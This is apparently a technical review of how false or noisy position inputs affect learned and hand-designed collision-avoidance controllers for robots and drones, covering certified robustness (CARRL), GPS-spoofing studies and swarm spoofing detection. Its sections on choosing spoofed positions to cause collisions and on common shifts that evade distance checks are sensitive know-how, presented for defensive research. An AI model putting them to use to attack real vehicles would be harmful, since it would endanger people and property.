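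Position errors of similar size caused hundreds of collisions when Hennes and colleagues ran ORCA without a margin, because ORCA used the positions to avoid other robots. Fan and colleagues' learned policy used positions mainly to find the direction of the goal. The source of each method's information about other robots probably explains much of the difference in collisions, although the experiments differed in other ways. Fan and colleagues did not run a hand-designed planner on the same real robots, and they conceded that the learned policy collided more often in the real world than in simulation.

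### What training with noise can teach

Training with noise can produce a margin that nobody wrote down. Suppose a robot near its goal can go straight ahead, with probability *q* of a collision, or take a safe detour that lasts one second longer. Under the reward of Long and colleagues, arrival earns 15 points and a collision costs 15. Ignoring the smaller terms, the direct route has an expected value of

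15(1 − *q*) − 15*q* = 15 − 30*q*.

Training discounts a reward by 1% for each step of delay. At ten steps per second, the detour's one-second delay reduces its value to 15 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 13.6 points. The detour is better when *q* exceeds roughly 5%.

If random errors in the neighbour's apparent sideways position have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, a robot that aims to clear that position by 8 centimetres has about a 5% chance of touching the real neighbour. Training would therefore push the network towards a margin of about 8 centimetres. If the standard deviation during training were 10 centimetres, the margin would grow to about 16. A real network only approximates this calculation, but its margin still depends on the errors present in training. A steady false offset of 50 centimetres would exceed either margin.

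Training can also teach a network to combine many readings. At a distance of 2 metres, a robot with a radius of 12 centimetres covers about 20 of the 512 laser beams used by Long and colleagues, so three scans give about 60 readings of it. If each reading has an independent random error of 6 centimetres, the average of all 60, corrected for motion, has an error of less than 1 centimetre. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the readings share. A hand-written tracking program could average the same readings, so part of this benefit comes from the sensor rather than from learning.

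Hart and Okhrin added noise to their trained policy's inputs by multiplying each one by a separate random factor with a mean of 1. When the factors had a standard deviation of 0.15, the policy still passed most of the test scenes. They did not test a hand-designed planner with the same noise, so the result cannot show which type degrades faster.

The test was also easier because the noise multiplied the predicted miss distance by a factor. When the vehicle is heading straight for an obstacle, that distance is zero and stays zero whatever the factor, so the input still indicated a direct collision however noisy it became. By contrast, the false report in the earlier head-on example changed the apparent miss distance from zero to 1.2 metres.

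### Recent planners and policies

Hand-designed planners can also account for noise. In *Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance With Model Predictive Path Integral*, Dergachev and Yakovlev (2025) start with a planner that simulates many random sequences of commands and combines them, giving the best sequences the most weight. They restrict the random commands so that the robot is likely to satisfy ORCA's half-plane limits, then tighten those limits to allow for errors in observation and movement.

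For position errors that are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ in every direction, the added radius is

*r* = σ√(−2 ln(1 − δ)),

where δ is the chosen probability that the true position lies within *r* of the reported one. At 95% the margin is about 2.4σ, or 12 centimetres when σ is 5 centimetres. In simulations with noisy observations and up to about a dozen robots, Dergachev and Yakovlev report that this planner did better than three other hand-designed methods, including a version of the same planner that assumed perfect sensing. A learned policy would face a much stronger rival here than ORCA without a margin, but their comparison did not include one.

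*CoRL-MPPI* (2025) combines the same type of planner with a policy trained by reinforcement learning for 60 million simulation steps. Its tests add random noise to the motion commands, so the robots move slightly differently from what the controller intended. This is common in real machines, but it is different from a wrong observation. The test scenes include circles similar to those used in training and a corridor unlike any training scene, which helps to separate general skill from familiarity.

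*LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy for palm-sized drones that have very little computing power. Each drone receives the positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours by radio. A low-resolution range sensor detects obstacles up to 2 metres away, and the network sets the thrust of each rotor. During training, a control barrier function detects when the drone is entering a dangerous state. The reward then stops favouring smooth, energy-saving flight, so the network learns to make abrupt manoeuvres when it needs them. The barrier function does not correct the drone's commands in flight.

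Chiu and colleagues report that their learned policy, LEARN, had a 10% higher success rate than two planners in simulations with up to 24 drones. It also used less computing and simpler sensors. They then flew six real drones indoors and outdoors at up to 2 metres per second, with all processing on board. Many earlier demonstrations used external motion-capture cameras to locate the robots, so their success shows little about tolerance of position errors. The LEARN flights are more informative about this, although ordinary errors on working drones differ from deliberately falsified positions.

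### What onboard sensing leaves exposed

A policy that detects its neighbours only with a laser scanner is unaffected by false or missing broadcasts, but it depends on what the scanner can detect. The scanner used by Long and colleagues covers only the half circle in front of the robot, which is why they did not allow the robots to reverse. Its range is 4 metres, so two robots approaching each other, each at 1 metre per second, would have about 2 seconds between detection and contact. A broadcast can reveal a neighbour earlier, or one hidden behind a wall, so a robot that ignores broadcasts loses some useful warnings. If the scan shows empty space where a neighbour is standing, no policy that relies on that scan alone, learned or hand-designed, can avoid the neighbour.

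Most of these robots also need an outside position estimate to find their goals. In Fan and colleagues' hybrid controller, the estimate somewhat affects avoidance too, because the controller chooses which rule to use by comparing the distance to the goal with the distance to the nearest obstacle.

A learned policy can still depend on broadcasts. The policy on the LEARN drones uses neighbours' positions received by radio, so a false report would go straight into the network's inputs.

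## How far do worst-case input errors degrade a learned policy, and can the damage be bounded?

In simulations by Everett and colleagues, errors of up to 23 centimetres in a neighbour's reported position greatly increased a learned policy's collisions when the errors were chosen to do the most harm. For ORCA, researchers can calculate the offset that causes a collision from the geometry of the encounter. A neural network's response depends on thousands of weights, so they have to search for harmful errors or calculate limits on their effect. Those limits apply to the reward the robot expects to earn, not to collisions. A robot that allows for large errors may also never reach its goal.

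### One robot and one neighbour

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) described the first version of the experiment, which the same researchers extended in 2020. A simulated robot moves at 1 metre per second past a single neighbour representing a pedestrian. At each step, the robot chooses one of 11 changes of heading, evenly spaced from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right.

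The policy is agent-level, like ORCA. Its inputs are the robot's goal, each agent's radius, and the neighbour's position and velocity. The network has two layers of 64 units and outputs an action value for each heading. The action value estimates the total future reward if the robot takes that heading now and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. Normally the robot takes the heading with the highest value.

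During training, the robot received correct observations and encountered neighbours that stood still, drove straight to their goals, or followed ORCA or another learned policy. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and 0 if time ran out before either happened.

In the tests, the researchers falsified only the neighbour's position. The neighbour drove straight to its goal at constant speed, so the robot had to avoid collisions on its own. Each result in the 2020 paper averages 100 trials across five random seeds, which set the starting points, goals and sizes of the agents. The 2019 paper used 500 runs per result.

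Collisions rose steeply with both random and worst-case errors, and the reward fell. The worst-case errors reached 23 centimetres in each coordinate. The random errors were spread evenly between −50 and 50 centimetres in each coordinate, so their average size was 25 centimetres, about the same as the largest worst-case error. However, the random errors changed direction from step to step, while the worst-case errors always favoured a bad heading.

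Everett and colleagues did not give ORCA the same false positions, so we cannot tell from the experiment which type of controller is more vulnerable. ORCA without a margin would probably have collided often too.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

The researchers then added a defence called CARRL (certified adversarially robust reinforcement learning) to the trained network without changing its weights. The undefended robot took the heading with the highest value at the neighbour's reported position. With CARRL, it takes the heading with the highest worst-case value across the positions near the reported one.

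The calculation starts with a range for each input. If the neighbour is reported to be 3.0 metres ahead and the designer allows for an error of up to 0.1 metres, the range runs from 2.9 to 3.1 metres. Inputs that the robot knows exactly have a range of zero width.

The program then carries these ranges through the network. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, so the program can compute the lowest and highest possible sums with simple arithmetic. The unit then applies a non-linear function, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A range that is entirely positive therefore passes through unchanged, and one that is entirely negative becomes zero.

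The difficulty comes when the range runs from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*. An exact calculation would have to consider both possibilities, and the number of combinations doubles with each unit of this kind. CARRL avoids this by enclosing the function between two parallel straight lines. For a sum *z*,

*u*/(*u* − *l*) × *z* ≤ output ≤ *u*/(*u* − *l*) × (*z* − *l*).

With straight lines in place of every bend, the lowest possible value of an action has a simple formula. Let *sᵢ* be the reported inputs and *εᵢ* the error allowed in each. The program combines the weights of all the layers into one coefficient *aᵢ* per input and a constant *c*. Then

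lower bound = *c* + Σ *aᵢsᵢ* − Σ *εᵢ*|*aᵢ*|.

The last term is the most that errors within the bound can subtract. The program repeats the calculation for every heading, and the robot takes the heading with the highest lower bound.

Earlier methods for checking image classifiers could calculate similar bounds, but they only showed whether an input error might change the classification. A robot has to act at every step, so a warning alone is of little use.

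### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a much smaller network has a single input *x*, the neighbour's sideways offset in metres, and two actions. One unit computes *h* = max(0, 1.2 − *x*), which grows as the neighbour gets closer to the robot's path. The network's output is 0.9 − 1.5*h* for the value of driving straight on and 0.7 − 0.2*h* for the value of turning. The numbers are invented for illustration.

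The reported offset is 1.2 metres, so *h* is zero and the ordinary policy drives straight on. If the designer allows for an error of up to 0.5 metres, the true offset could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7 metres, and *h* could be as high as 0.5.

| Action | Value at the reported offset | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.275 |
| Turn | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

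The defended robot turns because 0.60 is greater than 0.15. It gives up 0.2 in value if the report was correct, but avoids a much larger loss if the neighbour was really 0.7 metres away.

The straight lines make the upper bounds less accurate. The lower line allows *h* to fall to −0.25, although the unit never outputs a negative number. The calculated upper bound for driving straight on is therefore 1.275, while the true maximum is 0.90.

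CARRL uses both kinds of bound in its certificate, which limits how much value the robot loses by not knowing the true state:

loss ≤ (highest upper bound of any action) − (lower bound of the chosen action).

In the example this gives 1.275 − 0.60 = 0.675. The real loss cannot exceed 0.2, so the certificate is correct but loose.

### The cost of allowing for larger errors

As Everett and colleagues increased the allowed error, collisions fell for every size of random and worst-case error they tested. The reward rose until the allowed error reached about 0.1 metres and fell sharply above about 0.2. The best allowed error was close to the size of the error in worst-case tests, but smaller than the largest error in random tests, because most random errors were well below that maximum.

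Allowing for input errors can help a robot even when the allowance is too small for the guarantee to hold. In one run by Lütjens and colleagues, with random errors of up to 40 centimetres, the undefended robot hit its neighbour, while a robot that allowed for only 10 centimetres of error got past safely. The neighbour's true position would often have been outside the assumed range, so the certificate did not guarantee this result.

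At a setting of 2.0 metres, the robot fled from its neighbour even though the position it received was correct. This was partly because a range that wide includes situations unlike any in training, where the network's value estimates are unreliable. The straight-line bounds also become looser as the ranges widen. In one example with a large allowed error, the lowest value found by sampling was 0.3, but the calculated bound was 0.16.

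Even a perfectly trained network could make the robot drive away instead of heading for its goal. Driving away earns nothing. Heading for the goal earns 1 with probability *q* and, if the only other outcome is a collision, −0.25 the rest of the time. Ignoring the discount for delay, the expected reward is *q* − 0.25(1 − *q*), which is negative when *q* is below 20%. If the allowed error is so large that a collision is possible on every route, the worst-case value of each one can fall below zero. Lütjens and colleagues compare this to the freezing robot problem.

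The extra computing time is a smaller problem. Each decision took 1.85 milliseconds with the defence and 0.30 without it, on one desktop processor. The 2019 version needed about 20 milliseconds because it ran the network separately for each heading. A controller running ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per decision.

A slower method that calculates tighter bounds chose the same heading as CARRL more than 99% of the time for allowed errors below 0.1. The looseness of the fast bounds therefore made little difference at the most useful settings.

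Enlarging the neighbour's radius in the network's input is a simpler way to allow for a position error. Everett and colleagues tried this, and in the examples they show, the action values were even lower than CARRL's bounds. They argue that CARRL can be less cautious because the network's values reflect how the neighbour is likely to move. But this test only compares two ways of using the same network. Someone choosing a controller would learn more from a comparison of the defended policy with ORCA and a suitable margin.

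Excessive caution also reduced performance in tasks without navigation. Under worst-case errors of 0.075 on cartpole, allowing for an error of 0.1 restored the average score from 105 to the full 200, but allowing for larger errors lowered it again. In the video game Pong, the researchers made the ball appear up to 7 pixels below its true position. Over 50 games at each setting, the score was highest when the allowed error roughly matched the actual shift.

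### A neighbour that tries to collide

The 2020 paper tests a robot that received correct positions but faced a hostile neighbour. Once a second, a random draw determined whether the neighbour aimed at the robot's projected position or continued to its own goal. With the behaviour setting halfway between indifferent (0) and fully hostile (−1), the neighbour aimed at the robot about half the time.

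Some allowance for position error improved the reward against every hostile neighbour, and larger allowances tended to work better against more hostile ones. The gain was smaller than in the tests with false positions. With a cooperative neighbour, the defence made almost no difference.

None of this is guaranteed, because CARRL's bounds cover false observations and the observations here were true. The network was trained only with cooperative or indifferent neighbours, so its value estimates were wrong for a neighbour that was chasing the robot.

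### What the certificate leaves out

A lower bound on an action's value is not a limit on the chance of a collision. With this reward, and ignoring the discount, a value of 0.6 could mean that the robot reaches its goal 68% of the time and collides the other 32%, or that it reaches its goal 60% of the time and runs out of time in the rest, without ever colliding.

The bound also applies to the network's estimate of the reward. Everett and colleagues assume that training has made this estimate exact, but acknowledge that real training does not. They suggest widening the bounds by the size of the network's error, if it is known. The certificate would then account for this error, but the robot would still choose the same action, because every action's lower bound would fall by the same amount.

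The certificate also limits the loss from only one decision, while a collision usually results from a series of them. The network learned its values with correct observations, so each value estimates the outcome if the robot sees correctly after the current step. A spoofed position can last for many steps, and the robot can lose value at each one.

Like a margin in ORCA, the guarantee fails if the error is larger than the designer allowed for or if a neighbour is missing from the input.

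The drop in collisions was measured only in simulation with two agents. The simulated attacker chose false positions that would mislead the undefended network, so the tests do not show how well CARRL performs against an attacker who knows about it. With more neighbours, the robot would probably become too cautious at a smaller allowed error, because each extra neighbour adds two uncertain coordinates, each of which can lower the bound further.

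### Guarantees for a whole run

Later researchers have tried to bound the total reward over a whole run. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) review this work in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. Much of it uses policy smoothing, in which the designer adds random noise to every observation and runs the policy many times. Because the noise already blurs the input, a small deliberate error can change the results only slightly, and that change has a provable limit.

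Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, give the formula. Let *p* be the probability that the noisy policy earns at least a chosen reward when nobody interferes. With interference, the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *τ*/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *σ* is the standard deviation of the added noise. The attacker's budget *τ* is the square root of the sum of all the squared errors over the run.

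Suppose *p* is 95% and *σ* is 10 centimetres. A budget of 10 centimetres reduces the guaranteed probability to 74%, but a steady offset of only 1 centimetre uses up this budget in 100 steps. An offset of 23 centimetres over the same period requires a budget of 2.3 metres, and the guaranteed probability falls to nearly zero. Increasing the noise to 1 metre would raise it to about 26%, but only if the policy could still succeed 95% of the time with that much noise in its observations. These certificates therefore guarantee little against persistent spoofing of small robots.

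Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the certified reward quickly drops to zero as the error budget grows. It is also well below what the same policy earns without the added noise. Their training method, CAMP, raises the certified reward by widening the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, so that only a larger error can reverse their order. Widening the gap directly made the value estimates too high, so they train a second network in the ordinary way and train the main network to imitate its choices. CAMP achieved up to twice the certified reward of the methods they compared it with. The certified reward is a guaranteed minimum, which can be much lower than the reward the policy actually earns.

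Li and colleagues tested whether cautious training helps by training policies to avoid variable rewards as well as low average ones. This generally raised the certified minimum, especially when the attacker's budget was large, but too much risk aversion made the policies overly conservative and lowered it again. The tests used standard simulated control tasks and a machine replacement problem, where the policy decides when to replace worn equipment. CARRL's reward also rose and then fell as its allowed error grew, although the two methods add caution in different ways.

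### Looser bounds and the choice of error size

For networks that read camera images, calculated bounds can be far wider than the effects of attacks. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) describes robot policies trained on whole sets of possible inputs at once, which makes the calculation more accurate. Even so, the calculated range of actions was typically about 16 times as wide as the change caused by the strongest attack found within the same set. With three other training methods, it was more than 500 times as wide. The true worst case is somewhere between the attack and the bound, so a bound 500 times as wide gives a designer very little information.

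*Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) points out that designers often choose the allowed input error by trial and error, and that a size that suits one policy or task can be wrong for another. It proposes a separate limit for each input, calculated from how much reward the designer is willing to lose. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts from the lowest acceptable value and calculates how far the observations can depart from the designer's model before the policy's value falls below it.

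Both approaches help a designer find which inputs matter most and how much error a policy tolerates. Neither can establish how large a false input will be, because that depends on the attacker and on what the receiver accepts.

### Delivery drones with false satellite positions

Two studies from 2026 apply these ideas to traffic with many vehicles. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) simulated delivery drones that follow fixed routes and avoid one another by changing speed. Each drone receives the broadcast positions of up to five others within 500 metres. Coming within 100 metres of another drone counts as a near-collision.

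The researchers first trained a policy on correct observations. They then trained a second policy, replacing the correct observation with a false one with probability *R* at each one-second step. They chose each false observation to make the first network's value estimate as low as possible, shifting each position coordinate by up to 60 metres, each speed by up to 2 metres per second and each heading by up to 5 degrees.

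During this second stage, one penalty discouraged the policy from acting differently on true and false inputs. Another kept it close to the original policy when the inputs were true. Without the second penalty, near-collisions were frequent even with no false inputs. A policy that ignored its inputs would be insensitive to spoofing but useless for avoiding collisions.

The two policies were about equally safe with true observations. The ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions until *R* reached about 0.25, and the policy trained on false observations had almost none until about 0.35. At *R* = 0.95, the ordinary policy averaged about 18 near-collisions per run and the other about 5.

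Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected loss of value:

loss ≤ (*γR*/(1 − *γ*)) × *Q*ₘₐₓ × √(2*B*).

Here *γ* is the discount factor, *Q*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible size of an action value, and *B* measures the average difference between the policy's choices on true and false inputs. With their discount factor of 0.99, an *R* of 0.35 and an illustrative *B* of 0.01, the limit is about 4.9 × *Q*ₘₐₓ. But the loss can never exceed 2 × *Q*ₘₐₓ, because values lie between −*Q*ₘₐₓ and *Q*ₘₐₓ. For the limit to be useful, the policy's choices would have to be much more alike, with *B* below about 0.0017. The evidence of safety therefore comes from the simulations rather than the proof.

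Those simulations treat each second's false observation as independent of the last. Real satellite spoofing usually persists, and Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as the spoofing continues. They compared their policy only with one trained on true observations, so its benefit over a policy trained with ordinary noise, or over a hand-designed rule, is unknown.

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) left the ordinary policy unchanged and altered its inputs. Their program replaces the reported traffic with the most dangerous traffic possible within the allowed error, with drones closer together and approaching faster. At their preferred setting, two drones can appear up to 84 metres closer than reported. Averaged over different levels of false input, near-collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.02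 per run of about 65 drones.

With true positions, however, near-collisions rose from an average of 0.02 per run to 0.08, possibly because a drone that slows down for a nonexistent conflict gets in the way of the one behind it. These averages come from 100 runs, or about two near-collisions against eight, so part of the difference could be chance. The protection largely disappeared when the real error exceeded the error the researchers had assumed.

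Zongo and Wei also used the same worst-case traffic in a control barrier function that restricted the policy's commands, but this made almost no difference to safety. They think this is because the barrier function looked only one second ahead and disrupted longer sequences of speed changes that the policy had learned. They note that restricting commands can still provide a formal guarantee that does not depend on the policy, whereas altering the inputs cannot.

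Under heavy interference, the unprotected policy in the first study had about 18 near-collisions per run, while the one in the second had 0.67 even at the highest interference level. The studies modelled false inputs differently, and the second assumed that every heading was correct. Zongo and Wei warn that an attacker who could also falsify headings might defeat their method by making a head-on approach look like a crossing.

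## What happens to a drone swarm when one member is given a false position?

Giving one drone a false satellite position can make a different drone, whose own position is correct, hit an obstacle or another drone. Yao and colleagues searched for such failures in simulations of two hand-designed flocking rules and found them, on average, in 60.2% of missions with one rule and 86.5% with the other. Drones that measure their distances from each other may detect a false position, but not if an attacker shifts every drone's position by the same amount.

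### How flocking rules add up

A flocking controller computes a velocity for each goal, such as reaching the destination or avoiding an obstacle, and adds these velocities to get the drone's next command. In many models, drones move away from close neighbours, move towards distant ones, and match the velocity of those at medium range.

Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2014), in *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots*, flew ten drones this way without a central computer. Each drone read its position from a satellite receiver and broadcast it by radio. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, extended the method to 30 drones. In the 2018 version, a neighbour at a distance *r*, closer than a set range *r*₀, pushes the drone away at a speed of

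*p*(*r*₀ − *r*),

where *p* sets the strength of the push. Neighbours beyond *r*₀ do not push at all.

With this linear formula, an error of 1 metre in the distance changes the push by at most *p*, however close the neighbour is. *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013) gives this as a reason to prefer it to steeper formulas, which can produce sudden jumps when a measured position is wrong. If the push were proportional to 1/*r*², a neighbour 6 metres away that falsely appeared to be 1 metre away would push 36 times as hard. With the linear formula and a range of 10 metres, it would push 2.25 times as hard.

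The 2018 controller also limits the velocity difference between two drones to what they could remove by braking in the distance left. At high speeds this limit is roughly √(2*ar*), where *a* is the braking acceleration and *r* is now the distance to the stopping point. If *a* is 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 4 metres per second when *r* is 2 metres and 8 metres per second when *r* is 8 metres. A false position that placed a neighbour 6 metres too far away, raising *r* from 2 to 8 metres, could therefore let a drone approach that neighbour at twice the intended speed.

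*SwarmLab* (Soria, Schiano and Floreano, 2020) describes another widely used rule, by Olfati-Saber, which penalizes any departure from a regular lattice. Each drone moves away from neighbours that are too close and towards those that are too far. A further term aligns the drones' speeds and directions. Both rules represent obstacles as imaginary drones, which influence the real ones the same way neighbours do.

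These rules treat obstacle avoidance as one term in a sum, so other terms can outweigh it, whereas ORCA excludes unsafe velocities outright.

### How one drone's error reaches another

Suppose a drone is about to pass an obstacle on the right. The obstacle term pushes it right at 1.0 metre per second. A neighbour is flying 12 metres to its left, and the formation rule tries to keep the two drones 10 metres apart by adding a correction of 0.2 metres per second for every metre the gap differs from 10. The rule therefore pulls the drone left at 0.4 metres per second, so the drone moves right at 0.6.

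If the neighbour reports a position 5 metres too far to the left, the apparent gap is 17 metres and the pull rises to 1.4 metres per second. The drone now moves left at 0.4 metres per second, towards the obstacle. These numbers are invented. In a real controller, the obstacle term usually grows as the drone gets closer, so the drone may still turn away in time, depending on its speed, the weights of the terms and the positions of the other drones.

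Yao and colleagues attribute collisions with obstacles to a drone's attraction towards a neighbour that seems to have moved away. However, the rule that Vásárhelyi and colleagues published in 2018 keeps the drones together with virtual walls rather than explicit long-range attraction. Yao and colleagues used an adapted version, which may differ in this respect. A rule based only on repulsion could also fail, because a neighbour that appears to move away no longer repels the drone, and nothing then balances the repulsion from drones on the other side.

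A false position can also change which drones count as neighbours. SwarmLab, Soria and colleagues' simulator, lets users define neighbours as all drones within a certain radius or as a fixed number of the nearest drones. If the number is fixed, a distant drone that falsely appears close can take the place of a real neighbour. The controller would then ignore the real neighbour, which is as dangerous as never receiving its position.

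A false position report can affect drones that never receive it. A drone that swerves because of the report broadcasts its new, accurate position, and its neighbours respond to that movement.

The spoofed drone moves too, because it steers by its own false position. If that position is 5 metres to the left of its place in the formation, its controller will tend to move it 5 metres to the right. Its reported position then fits the formation again, but the drone is 5 metres from where its neighbours expect it.

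### Missions with one spoofed drone

Yao and colleagues tested the 2018 rule and the Olfati-Saber rule in SwarmLab. They call the 2018 rule the Vicsek algorithm, after the physicist Tamás Vicsek, who helped develop it. It is more elaborate than the 1995 Vicsek model, in which particles only align their directions. As tested, both rules relied entirely on satellite positions to avoid collisions.

In the Vicsek missions, the swarm flew 233.5 metres to a destination, with one obstacle about halfway. The Olfati-Saber missions took place in a 300-metre square with 14 obstacles. The researchers used swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones and gave one drone a constant sideways position error of 5 or 10 metres for part of the mission. They ran 100 missions for each combination of rule, swarm size and error.

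A mission counted as a failure if a drone with a correct position collided or stopped making progress. The researchers did not count crashes caused directly by the spoofed drone. Without false positions, no mission ended in a collision.

Yao and colleagues tried two programs that searched each mission for a drone and a time period in which giving that drone false positions would cause a failure. The table shows the percentage of missions in which each program found a failure.

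| Rule and search | Position error (m) | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, weaker search | 5 | 21 | 36 | 54 |
| Vicsek, weaker search | 10 | 49 | 59 | 74 |
| Vicsek, stronger search | 5 | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| Vicsek, stronger search | 10 | 49 | 65 | 94 |
| Olfati-Saber, weaker search | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Olfati-Saber, weaker search | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Olfati-Saber, stronger search | 5 | 61 | 87 | 97 |
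| Olfati-Saber, stronger search | 10 | 75 | 99 | 100 |

With the Vicsek rule, all the collisions were between a drone and the obstacle. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the rule giving more weight to keeping formation than to avoiding collisions. The Olfati-Saber rule gives more weight to avoiding collisions, but its drones still collided with one another. In one case, a drone was drawn towards an obstacle, became trapped between it and the surrounding drones, and was hit by another drone. In another, two drones collided when one steered around an obstacle and crossed the other's path.

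The Olfati-Saber missions had more obstacles, and the search could succeed by making any two drones collide, so the results do not show that the Olfati-Saber rule is inherently more vulnerable. With five drones and one obstacle, there are 10 pairs of drones that could collide but only five possible collisions between a drone and the obstacle. With 15 drones, the numbers are 105 and 15.

Larger swarms failed more often under both rules, which Yao and colleagues attribute to crowding. The drones started within 50 metres of the mission's starting point whatever their number, so larger swarms were also denser. The search also had more pairs to choose from, with 20 ways to pick one drone to spoof and another to disrupt in a swarm of five, and 210 in a swarm of 15. The experiment does not separate these effects, so a large swarm with wide spacing might fail less often than those in the table.

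### A search that finds nothing

The stronger search found failures more often with the Olfati-Saber rule than with the Vicsek rule. The weaker search alone would have made the Olfati-Saber rule look much safer, because it found failures in 48.8% of Vicsek missions on average and in none of the 600 Olfati-Saber missions.

Yao and colleagues explain that the weaker search chose drones using a model of how strongly each one influences the others. The model did not suit the Olfati-Saber formations, so the search mostly tried pairs of drones that could not produce a failure. The weaker search also needed careful manual tuning and could miss a harmful input without it. The stronger search relied on fewer assumptions but took 4.2 times as long on the Vicsek missions.

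Running more missions with the weaker search would not have revealed the problem, because a harmful input can exist in every mission without the search finding it. If the search found none in 600 independent random missions, its chance of finding one in a given mission would be below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but harmful inputs could still be common.

The stronger search has the same limitation. It found failures in 28% of missions but did not prove the other 72% safe, so each percentage in the table is a minimum for the missions tested. CARRL's certificate, by contrast, sets an upper limit on the loss, and neither kind of result can replace the other.

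The percentages also don't measure the chance that an arbitrary false position causes a crash. With five Vicsek drones and a 10-metre error, choosing the drone and timing at random caused failures in 8% of missions, compared with 49% for the weaker search. Most false positions of this size apparently do little harm.

### From the simulator to a real swarm

Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the flocking rule, the planned route and the obstacle's location. The attacker can falsify one drone's position without affecting the others, but cannot read or change radio messages or add a drone to the swarm. Protocols that make the drones agree on what each one reported would not help, because all the drones receive the same wrong position.

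The researchers changed position readings in software instead of transmitting false signals. Their simulations left out wind and other disturbances, and a program could repeat the same mission until it found a failure. A real attacker would probably have one attempt, at a flight that differed slightly from any rehearsal. The percentages may therefore overstate how often a real attack would succeed, but they can still help a designer find weaknesses before a flight.

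The errors of 5 and 10 metres are small compared with the length of the mission but large for the spacing of a dense swarm. In the 2018 flights, 30 drones flew without collisions with satellite errors of 2 to 3 metres, partly because Vásárhelyi and colleagues had strengthened the repulsion after finding the best settings in simulation. The smallest gap between any two drones was typically between 5 and 15 metres, so a 10-metre error could be as large as the whole gap.

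The two rules were the only controllers in the study, so the failure rates don't measure how learned policies would perform. A learned policy that uses broadcast positions, such as the one on the LEARN drones, would receive the same false distance to the spoofed neighbour. It might respond more or less strongly than a flocking rule. To find out, researchers would have to run both kinds of controller in the same missions with equally thorough searches.

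The Vicsek rule is also only partly hand-designed. Engineers wrote its equations, but an optimisation program chose its 11 parameters in simulation. For each flying speed, the program tested 15,000 combinations, each in a simulated 10-minute flight with 100 drones, and scored them on collisions, speed and how well the drones stayed together. The simulations included a one-second radio delay and random position errors, but no deliberately chosen ones.

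### Checking positions against measured distances

Drones can check one another's reported positions by measuring the distances between them with separate radio equipment. If *zᵢ* and *zⱼ* are two reported positions and *dᵢⱼ* is the measured distance, the simplest check raises an alarm when

| |*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*| − *dᵢⱼ* | > θ,

where θ allows for ordinary errors. Suppose two drones are 10 metres apart and one reports a position 5 metres too far away, directly along the line between them. The reported distance is 15 metres, so the mismatch is 5 metres. If the error is at right angles to the line, the reported distance is only 11.2 metres and the mismatch is 1.2. Neighbours in several directions therefore make a false position easier to detect.

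A mismatch between two drones' reported positions and the measured distance between them shows that at least one of the positions is wrong, but not which one. To work out which, Bi, Li and colleagues (2023) combine evidence from the whole swarm in *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations*. Their program first marks both drones in every pair with a large mismatch as suspects. It then adds suspects back to the trusted group and clears them if some set of positions could fit all the reports and measured distances within the permitted errors.

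One version tests each suspect together with its neighbours, so a single false report can keep several honest drones flagged as suspects. Another version tests the drones individually when the group fails the test, which lets it handle malicious drones that coordinate their reports to get an honest one flagged. This second version finds more of the false reports but also wrongly flags more honest drones.

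Bi and colleagues compared their detection methods with two simpler ones, one of which picked randomly from the initial list of suspects. They report that their methods improved detection by up to 65% when malicious drones acted independently, 55% when they colluded and 51% when some acted independently and others colluded. Detection worsened as distance measurements became noisier or more drones sent false reports.

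The test conditions were favourable. If the longest measurable distance were 30 metres, the random errors in positions and distances would have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, far smaller than the satellite positioning errors in the 2018 flights.

The standard tolerance is also loose. It allows the squares of the reported and measured distances to differ by up to a quarter of the square of the longest measurable distance, or 225 square metres in this example. The check would accept a neighbour 10 metres away that appeared to be 15 metres away, because the squares differ by only 125 square metres. Bi and colleagues note that users can adjust the tolerance to suit their equipment.

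A tighter check could probably detect the errors in the Yao study. In simulation, Park and Yoo's method in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) could reliably identify individual spoofed drones when the false offset exceeded about 1.5 metres. The simulated distance measurements were accurate to about 10 centimetres and the satellite positions to about 50 centimetres, and some drones also had an independent source of position. The smallest detectable offset would probably be larger with satellite errors of 2 to 3 metres. Park and Yoo did not test whether their method detects a false position soon enough to prevent a collision.

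### When every position shifts together

Distance checks fail if every reported position shifts by the same amount, because the reported positions still match the measured distances. No method that uses only relative positions and distances can detect such a shift. Park and Yoo reproduced the method of Bi and colleagues and tested it with a gradual common shift. The method raised an alarm in 1 of 60 runs (1.7%), which is no better than chance, since they had set it to give false alarms in 5% of normal runs.

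The drones should still avoid one another, but the whole formation is in the wrong place relative to obstacles at fixed map coordinates, so drones may hit those obstacles.

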